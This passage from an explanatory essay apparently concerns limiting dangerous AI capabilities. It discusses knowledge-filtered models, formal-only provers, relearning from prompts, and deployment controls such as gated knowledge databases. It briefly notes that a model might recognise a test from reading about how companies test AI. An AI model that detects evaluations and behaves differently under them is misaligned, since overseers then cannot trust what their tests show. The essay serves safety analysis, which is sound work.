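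The researchers wanted questions that anyone could answer after reading the abstract, so the test shows only that a filtered model can look up a fact, which is much less than learning a subject. The filtered models could also read English and had learned ordinary biology. A prover trained only on formal statements couldn't read the abstract, so anyone teaching it biology would have to write the biology in its formal language.

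Relearning a whole subject may take more text than a prompt can hold. Shilov and colleagues' model needed 92 million tokens to recover its knowledge of biology, and a prompt of a million tokens is about 1 per cent of that. This gap doesn't guarantee safety, though, because an attacker needs only the facts relevant to one task, and a much stronger model would probably learn more from each page.

Some dangerous abilities depend mostly on knowing facts. For example, a model that is good at inference might recognize a test after reading a few paragraphs about how companies test AI. Other abilities seem to need practice. Carrying out cyberattacks may be one, since the models in the *POMA* experiments gained almost nothing from the help they received.

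A superhuman prover might need less practice if its prompt contained an exact model of the target. Given the full rules of a program, it could test attacks in its own search, much as a chess program practises by playing against itself. Software can come with such rules because it is written in a precise language. Nobody can write down exact rules for how a security guard will respond to a lie, so a formal prompt would restore far more skill at cyber attack than at persuasion.

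Facts in a prompt are also easier to control than facts in a model's parameters. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when the model works for trusted users. A company running a formal-only prover could similarly check which programs users ask about and start a fresh copy for each request. An outsider who downloaded the prover could ignore both restrictions.

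### Who translates

Someone still has to turn the real problem into a formal one. For software, an ordinary program can do part of this without AI by translating source code into logical formulas under fixed rules, much as a compiler translates it into processor instructions. People would still have to write the specification and, for a power grid or a medical device, the world model.

A general-purpose model could do this faster, but it would need the knowledge the prover lacks and its own safeguards. Specialized provers are poorly suited to the task, since those tested on AMBER often skipped even the definitions they had to write.

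Roland and colleagues' modules could make a compromise possible. A developer could train one model and switch on its cybersecurity module to translate a login system into formal statements. People would check the statements, and a second copy of the model, with the module switched off, would search for the proof. The second copy would still know a great deal about people, so this arrangement would protect better against cyber attack than persuasion. It also depends on the module containing most of the dangerous skill, which nobody has tested in a model that can carry out serious attacks.

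A prover that doesn't know what its symbols mean also can't warn people about a mistake in the translation. Suppose an engineer defines `GavePassword` so that an empty password counts. A general-purpose model might point out that this would let anyone in. A formal-only prover would have only the statement that `P x` implies `Q x`, and would return a valid proof that the login system is safe.
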